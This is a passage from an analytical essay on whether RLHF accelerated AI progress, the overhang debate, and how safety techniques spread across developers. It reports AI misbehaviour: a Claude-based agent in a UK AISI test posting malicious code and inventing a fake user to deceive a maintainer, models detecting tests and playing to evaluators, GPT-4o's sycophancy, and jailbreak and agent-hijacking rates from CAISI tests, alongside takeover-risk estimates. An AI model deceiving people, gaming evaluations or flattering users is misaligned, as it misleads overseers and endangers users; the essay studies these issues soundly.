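Later evidence also modestly favors RLHF. The Zephyr experiments weakly favored comparisons over imitation. Many open chatbots of 2023 worked adequately with imitation alone, which seems to support Christiano, but some, like Alpaca and Vicuna, imitated models already trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had doubted that RLHF would work on Sparrow, and Ngo quotes him as saying afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Christiano's "nearly as well" looks too strong. Habryka's claim that RLHF was almost the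 only difference also looks too strong, because the underlying model had improved a good deal since GPT-3.

### Whether others would have built it anyway

Christiano was sure that someone would have developed RLHF eventually. He thought ChatGPT came from a team led by John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano believed Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was not persuaded, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would speed up AI. Habryka wanted to see a company using RLHF that had not got it from Christiano's circle.

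There is no clear case on record of a lab adopting RLHF before ChatGPT without safety researchers leading the work. Habryka said that only Anthropic had set up RLHF besides OpenAI. He overlooked DeepMind's Sparrow, but Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, led that project. Meta adopted RLHF only after ChatGPT had shown its value. This does not show that RLHF would have taken many more years without safety researchers, because once they had published the method, nobody had a reason to invent it again. But in 2022 the other people who might have done the work were usually safety researchers too, so "someone else would have done it" was less reassuring than it sounded.

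One commenter told Christiano that if others would have built RLHF anyway, his work had achieved nothing for safety either. Christiano replied that doing something earlier and more cleanly matters. That is fair, but the head start then counts toward the harm too, so we need to know how long it was.

### How much ChatGPT sped things up

ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months, which analysts at the bank UBS called the fastest growth of any consumer internet application they could recall. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when he saw the figure.

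Christiano at first called the $10 billion estimate unreasonable because too many other things had influenced AI investment for ChatGPT to account for that much of it. He later acknowledged that this reasoning was flawed, because the variances of independent causes (the squares of their typical effects) add up, not the effects themselves. If AI investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each typically change it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

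The two disagreed less than they had thought. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, counting internal spending at companies like Google, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano was happy to accept that. He guessed that a lasting increase of this size would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) by one to two weeks. An increase in a single year would speed it up by less than a week. Allowing for everything else, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

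Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly toward AGI than most AI spending does, so he gave it three to five times the weight, which raises Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks to 3 to 10. The rest of Habryka's estimate comes from his belief that investment leads to more investment, and from a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race between companies. He also worried that governments would find AI harder to regulate with Google and Microsoft both committed. Another commenter thought large companies might welcome rules that burden smaller rivals.

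These estimates rest on other guesses, and the investment total is also uncertain. One commenter calculated that $50 billion a year at a single technology company would pay for about 55,000 AI staff and their equipment, which seemed far too many, and suggested that $50 billion was the total for all the major companies together. A lower total would make the same $10 billion a larger share. RLHF is also responsible for only part of ChatGPT's effect. Habryka said at least half, which on his numbers comes to at least four to eight weeks. Christiano would have said much less. The disagreement is roughly between days and a couple of months, and whether that matters depends on what safety researchers would have done with the time.

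### The overhang argument after the investment boom

Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back would create an overhang, a store of unused potential that developers could later exploit all at once. Suppose computing power doubles every year and a neglected technique is worth a further eightfold increase. Adopting the technique while models are weak does little harm, but if developers all adopt it in one later year, their effective computing power rises 16-fold that year, just when safety researchers most need time to study dangerous models. Christiano applied the same reasoning to money. He preferred a world where training the first transformative AI costs $10 billion to one where it costs $1 billion, because spending would have less room to shoot up from the higher figure. He thought such effects would cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI by avoiding RLHF.

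Ngo thinks the boom has discredited this argument. His simplest objection is that progress compounds, so earlier work lets people do more later. The argument also needs some limit that early progress cannot loosen, and he complains that safety researchers found reasons to speed up progress on every candidate in turn. The last limit they fell back on was the supply of chips, but ChatGPT's success helped draw enormous sums into chips and data centers. According to figures Ngo cites, AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies now spend more on capital projects than the world invests in oil and gas production. He adds that many safety researchers now expect AI systems to start improving AI software rapidly on existing chips, in which case scarce chips would not prevent a sudden jump.

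Several commenters defended a narrower version of the argument. They agreed that working on AI earlier brings powerful AI sooner, but said that progress *at any given level of ability* would be slower, because the world would have fewer chips when it reached that level. They said this would hold even if AI systems improved their own software, since they would have less hardware to run on. Another commenter answered that the timing had worked out badly, because self-improvement now looked likely to arrive just as spending on hardware was growing fastest. Marks, who defended Christiano on other points, called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

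High spending is consistent with Christiano's argument, since he expected spending to rise eventually and wanted it to rise early. But early success seems to have increased the supply of money and chips as well as using it up. Without ChatGPT, the same boom might have come later and been steeper, though nobody can test this. Still, the claim that overhangs cancel *most* of the benefit of delay holds only if a boom of nearly the same size was coming anyway, and there is little evidence for that.

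### Christiano's warnings in 2026

By November 2026 Christiano had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation and was far more alarmed. He opened his talk at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto with "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be no more able to stop them than one person could stop the US military. In the interview *Paul Christiano*, he told Patel (2026) that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down, and put the risk of takeover in that year at around 10%. He also wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms. Constantin (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* as saying, "I think they should stop that right now."

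His call for a pause now is consistent with his having accepted faster progress in 2017, because his overhang argument was that time is most valuable when dangerous systems are close.

Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, also described RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping. Christiano's example came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and invented a fake user to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that he also said models can notice when they are being tested and adjust to what they think the evaluator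 wants. The Claude episode is weak evidence about RLHF in particular, since developers now also train agents on tasks that a program checks, and that could equally teach a model to get the result by any means.

None of this contradicts Christiano's 2023 post. He already expected simple RLHF to fail on very capable systems, and a month later he gave a talk called *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023). Gaming the grading is the kind of failure he wanted researchers to be able to study in models.

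His new estimates do weaken the defense in two other ways. He had justified RLHF largely as a step toward better methods, and according to Patel he now thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The lost time would also matter more. If superintelligence arrived within a year, the one to four weeks that Christiano attributed to ChatGPT would be 2 to 8% of the remaining time, and Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks would be 15 to 31%.

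## Why it spread, and whether other safety techniques will follow

RLHF is the clearest case of a technique from safety research that nearly every developer adopted, whatever its effect on the pace of AI. Whether other safety techniques will spread the same way depends on why this one did. Perhaps RLHF made models both safer and more useful, so developers adopted it to compete. Perhaps developers wanted a way to steer their products, and used it for safety only under pressure from customers, publicity or the law. Or perhaps careful companies made a safety technique practical enough for others to copy, and could do so again on purpose.

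### Safety and usefulness at the same time

Safety researchers have often assumed that making a system safe will carry an alignment tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post, argues that RLHF shows the opposite can happen. GPT-4 is far more useful than its base model, and RLHF also makes models less likely to produce toxic or dangerous text. The leading developers all use RLHF, including some that seem to care little about safety, because they could not compete without it. The post also cites Anthropic's 2022 finding that RLHF did not lower its large models' benchmark scores. It treats RLHF as an early, imperfect example that probably won't work on much more capable systems. The ideal would be a technique that removed the risk of catastrophe and improved performance so much that anyone trying to build AGI had to use it.

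This argument applies even to companies that consider the safety risks nonsense, because they still want models that follow instructions and do not make things up.

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, applies similar reasoning to alignment in general. He thinks the pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. His evidence comes from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor. In Petri, one model tries to elicit deception, sabotage or flattery from another in realistic conversations, and a third model scores the result. Scores for misaligned behavior fell sharply during 2025, while models became more capable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all made progress, with Elon Musk's xAI the exception.

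The exception matters because the question is whether competition influences every developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already employed many safety researchers, so their progress may reflect what those researchers wanted as much as what the market rewarded. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, welcomed the audits as a "metric to hill-climb on". Training toward a score is useful but risky, because a company can improve the score more than the behavior, as happened with the summaries in 2020. Rinehart himself warns that the trend may not hold for much more capable models.

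The main objection to the negative alignment tax came in a reply to the 2024 post. RLHF improves whatever the raters reward, and without other instructions they will probably reward helpfulness and good behavior together. The commenter doubted that rewarding helpfulness alone would make a model less capable, and thought it might help, since users often complain about refusals. If so, harmlessness still carries a tax, but the gains from helpfulness hide it. The post's defenders answered that RLHF by its nature improves both, and that it accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model. But that answer is about their combined effect and doesn't address whether harmlessness alone carries a tax.

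The evidence from 2022 and 2023 supports the commenter. Anthropic's crowdworkers, when they judged only helpfulness, preferred the assistant trained for helpfulness alone, and Zephyr's developers raised a benchmark score by removing safety behavior from their data. However, the objection does not apply to everything people mean by safety. Customers want a model that makes things up less often, and InstructGPT did so about half as often as GPT-3 on some tasks, although its labelers had put helpfulness first. Safety and usefulness overlap a good deal when it comes to following instructions and getting facts right, but much less when a customer wants something the model ought to refuse.

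Another commenter noted that alignment work could make models more useful on average while a dangerous version of transformative AI remained easier to build than a safe one. The post's defenders accepted this and said it was a reason to look for techniques that improve both safety and performance, so that developers drop methods that improve only performance.

### A way to steer products

RLHF can train a model toward almost any behavior that raters can recognize. One critic of the 2024 post observed that developers could use it to make spambots by rewarding messages that sound human and sell things, and that this would be easier than using it to catch spambots. If developers adopted RLHF as a general tool for steering models, the safety of those models depends on what the developers wanted them to do.

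Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, give the most systematic account of what companies want from safety techniques. They assess whether each technique protects a company's reputation, helps it comply with regulation, or makes its products more useful. RLHF does all three. It makes offensive answers less likely, can reduce illegal output, and makes models much more helpful, which they consider its largest benefit. Few other techniques do as well. For example, making AI agents less inclined to seek power could make them less valuable, because the persistent planning involved in seeking power also makes an agent good at managing a supply chain.

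Delaney and colleagues also sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback, one was about building misaligned models to study them, and none was about limiting the damage a misaligned model could do. The researchers expected companies to favor methods like RLHF that bring benefits quickly over speculative ones like debate.

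These figures count published research, not what companies do to their products. At least one of the forecasts also now looks too pessimistic. Delaney and colleagues thought that work on deliberately misaligned models might progress slowly without outside funding, but by mid-2025 it was an active area of research at Anthropic. This suggests that a company's values can sometimes make up for weak commercial incentives, though it is less reassuring about companies with different values.

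### Making safety cheap enough to copy

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, thinks a careful company can do something about those incentives. He argues in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded that July, that such a company can do the expensive early work on a safety measure, find out what breaks, and keep going until the measure is cheap and compatible with a competitive product. Other companies are then more likely to adopt it, and face some pressure to do so. He compares this to solar power, which needed years of subsidized research before it could compete with coal on its own.

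Karnofsky offers RLHF as "a great example", at least for people who think RLHF is good. He acknowledges that others take its popularity as a sign that it was a commercial innovation all along, and he declines to say which view is right. He says Anthropic can afford the early work because many of its best people joined to do it, so spending on safety partly pays for itself in recruitment.

He acknowledges that he is not neutral. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president and co-founder, which gives him a large financial stake in the company. His argument would also justify what Anthropic already does, since he says a company has to be near the front of the race to develop and demonstrate such measures.

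Part of this history is consistent with the idea that companies will adopt safety techniques from their competitors. OpenAI found a way to recover most of the performance that models lost in RLHF training, Anthropic published its comparison data, and Meta used both companies' work for Llama 2. But Meta also got a better chatbot, so the spread of RLHF can't show whether a competitor would copy a measure that only reduced risk, even one that was easy to adopt.

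Karnofsky thinks many competing AI companies do not believe in the risks, and some may not care. He rejects the common picture in which every AI company would like to slow down and only fear of the others prevents it. His view implies that safety measures will be harder to spread. A company that sees no point in a measure will adopt it only if it takes little money and effort, or if outsiders make refusing it embarrassing.

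### Safety results across developers

Official tests show large differences in how hard different developers' models are to misuse, which suggests that RLHF and its descendants do not reliably bring safety with them. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. When tested with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals, the most secure DeepSeek model, an updated R1, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

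DeepSeek had trained the original R1 with a separate safety reward model, so it had not simply ignored safety. But training against unsafe answers evidently did not make the model hard to trick. CAISI has a stake in these results, and the US commerce secretary used them to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. American developers may also have prepared for that particular jailbreak. Neither point seems likely to account for a gap this wide.

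GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried hijacked an agent built on the model, but attacks tailored to it succeeded sooner than those tailored to closed American models. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks that involved writing working exploits for software flaws without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

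This result is surprisingly good for a company whose description of GLM-5 listed no separate safety goal, so published accounts of training are a poor guide to how models behave. Part of the pattern fits the view that developers make models safe where customers benefit. A hijacked agent harms its user, while a model that helps with exploits is also useful to legitimate security researchers. But GLM-5.2 also refused openly malicious requests, which benefits customers little. Z.ai may be protecting its reputation, or it may think such refusals are right.

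The comparison with American models also doesn't show how much safety each company's training produced. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra safeguards in place, but it ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any safeguards Z.ai may add to its own service. The comparison is still a fair test of what someone who downloads GLM-5.2 can do with it.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a similar case. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, so its failure to refuse matters in practice. The tests reveal little about whether American models would have refused, because the testers had switched off those models' outer safeguards to measure their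 full ability.

In an earlier CAISI test, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. One would expect this gap if developers steer models hardest where China's content rules apply, though differences between Chinese and English training text could also produce some of it.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

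On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more eager to please. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, and acknowledges that this can endanger people's mental health.

ChatGPT became sycophantic partly because OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, neither OpenAI's usual evaluations nor its small-scale user tests had detected the problem. Some experts had raised concerns about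 how the model communicated, but OpenAI had no test for excessive agreeableness and released the update anyway.

OpenAI repaired the model in just three days, and no regulator had to act. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, cited the repair as evidence that upset customers can make a company fix a safety problem. He expected that once one company found a solution, its rivals would feel pressure to find one too (Adler, 2025).

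But OpenAI corrected the problem quickly because anyone using ChatGPT could see it, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of users at 500 million a week. The users who tried the update before its release had not alerted OpenAI to the problem, and users' clicks of approval had helped cause the flattery. Subtler flattery might have stayed in place and even looked like an improvement. Most users would also have no reason to complain if a model gave a handful of people dangerous help with biology.

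### Techniques that cost more or sell less

Adler uses the term "adoption problem" for the difficulty of getting every relevant developer to use safe enough practices. Comparing RLHF with techniques that do less for customers shows the problem most clearly.

| Technique | Cost to the developer | What customers notice | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for helpfulness | Under 2% of GPT-3's training computation for InstructGPT, plus human ratings | Much better answers | Nearly every chatbot developer, often with AI feedback; Meta took 16 months |
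| Training for harmlessness | Some loss of helpfulness | Fewer offensive answers, more refusals | Common but uneven |
| Misuse classifiers | Development work, extra computation, some harmless requests blocked | Mostly the wrongly blocked requests | Anthropic by 2025; OpenAI also had outer safeguards by 2026 |
| Published safety frameworks | Low to publish, possibly high to follow | Very little | Meta took 17 months; the number of companies more than doubled in 2025 |
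| Promises to pause unilaterally | Possibly the company's place among the leaders | Delayed products | Anthropic dropped its promise in 2026 |

A safety framework is a company's plan for which protections it will add when its models reach particular dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Meta took 17 months to follow, which Adler uses to argue that a "race to the top" is slow. The delay alone is weak evidence, because Meta also took 16 months after the InstructGPT paper to release a chatbot with RLHF. But Llama 2 took more work than a framework, which is a document. Meta had to gather human comparisons on a huge scale for Llama 2, and still released it within eight months of ChatGPT.

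The timing of Meta's framework also suggests that rivals had little influence on it. Meta published it about a week before a summit in Paris, the deadline for pledges companies had made in Seoul. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that several other companies would publish theirs the same week, and complained that Meta's gave no details on how the company would assess risks. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* objected that a model would cross Meta's threshold only if it had every ability needed to carry out a threat, so fewer models would need protections. Frameworks did spread, but a company can publish one without committing itself to much.

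Promises to pause are the hardest case, because a company that kept one could lose its position and its customers would gain nothing. Readers saw such promises in several companies' frameworks. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea for these frameworks, says this was never their main purpose. He says the original proposal let a company go ahead if its competitors were doing so with equally poor protections, as long as it was open about it. He told 80,000 Hours that stopping while others continued would reduce the risk very little and would sacrifice the good that Anthropic could do as a leading company. Speaking only for himself, he said he would want to stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to.

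Seven months later, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Even someone who accepts Karnofsky's reasoning could find this discouraging. If Anthropic would not keep its promise while competitors kept advancing, there is little reason to expect a less careful company to make and keep one.

Misuse classifiers, which are separate models that detect and block dangerous requests or answers, are a better test of whether a careful company can spread a safety technique by making it cheap. Karnofsky says that Anthropic's version, Constitutional Classifiers, makes jailbreaking much harder, and that it took a good deal of effort to make it work and more to make it cheap enough for others to adopt easily. According to CAISI, whose tests included classifiers where the developer used them, the public versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 both had safeguards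 outside the model itself by July 2026. This is at best weak evidence that such measures spread to careless developers, because OpenAI has its own safety researchers and may have arrived at its safeguards independently.

Open-weight models are a bigger obstacle than cost. A classifier protects a model only while the developer controls the computers it runs on. Anyone who downloads the weights of GLM-5.2 can run it without a classifier, and CAISI notes that people can also remove the refusals trained into the model. Even if classifiers cost nothing and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot all put them on their own services, their downloadable models would be no harder to misuse.

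Adler concludes that competition must be paired with rules that raise the minimum standard. Karnofsky agrees, and sees no way to reduce the risk to a low level without government policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also agrees, and writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that governments can "coerce unwilling actors who are skeptical of these risks". He adds that the skeptics might be right and that regulation often backfires, so he wants the simplest and lightest rules that will work.
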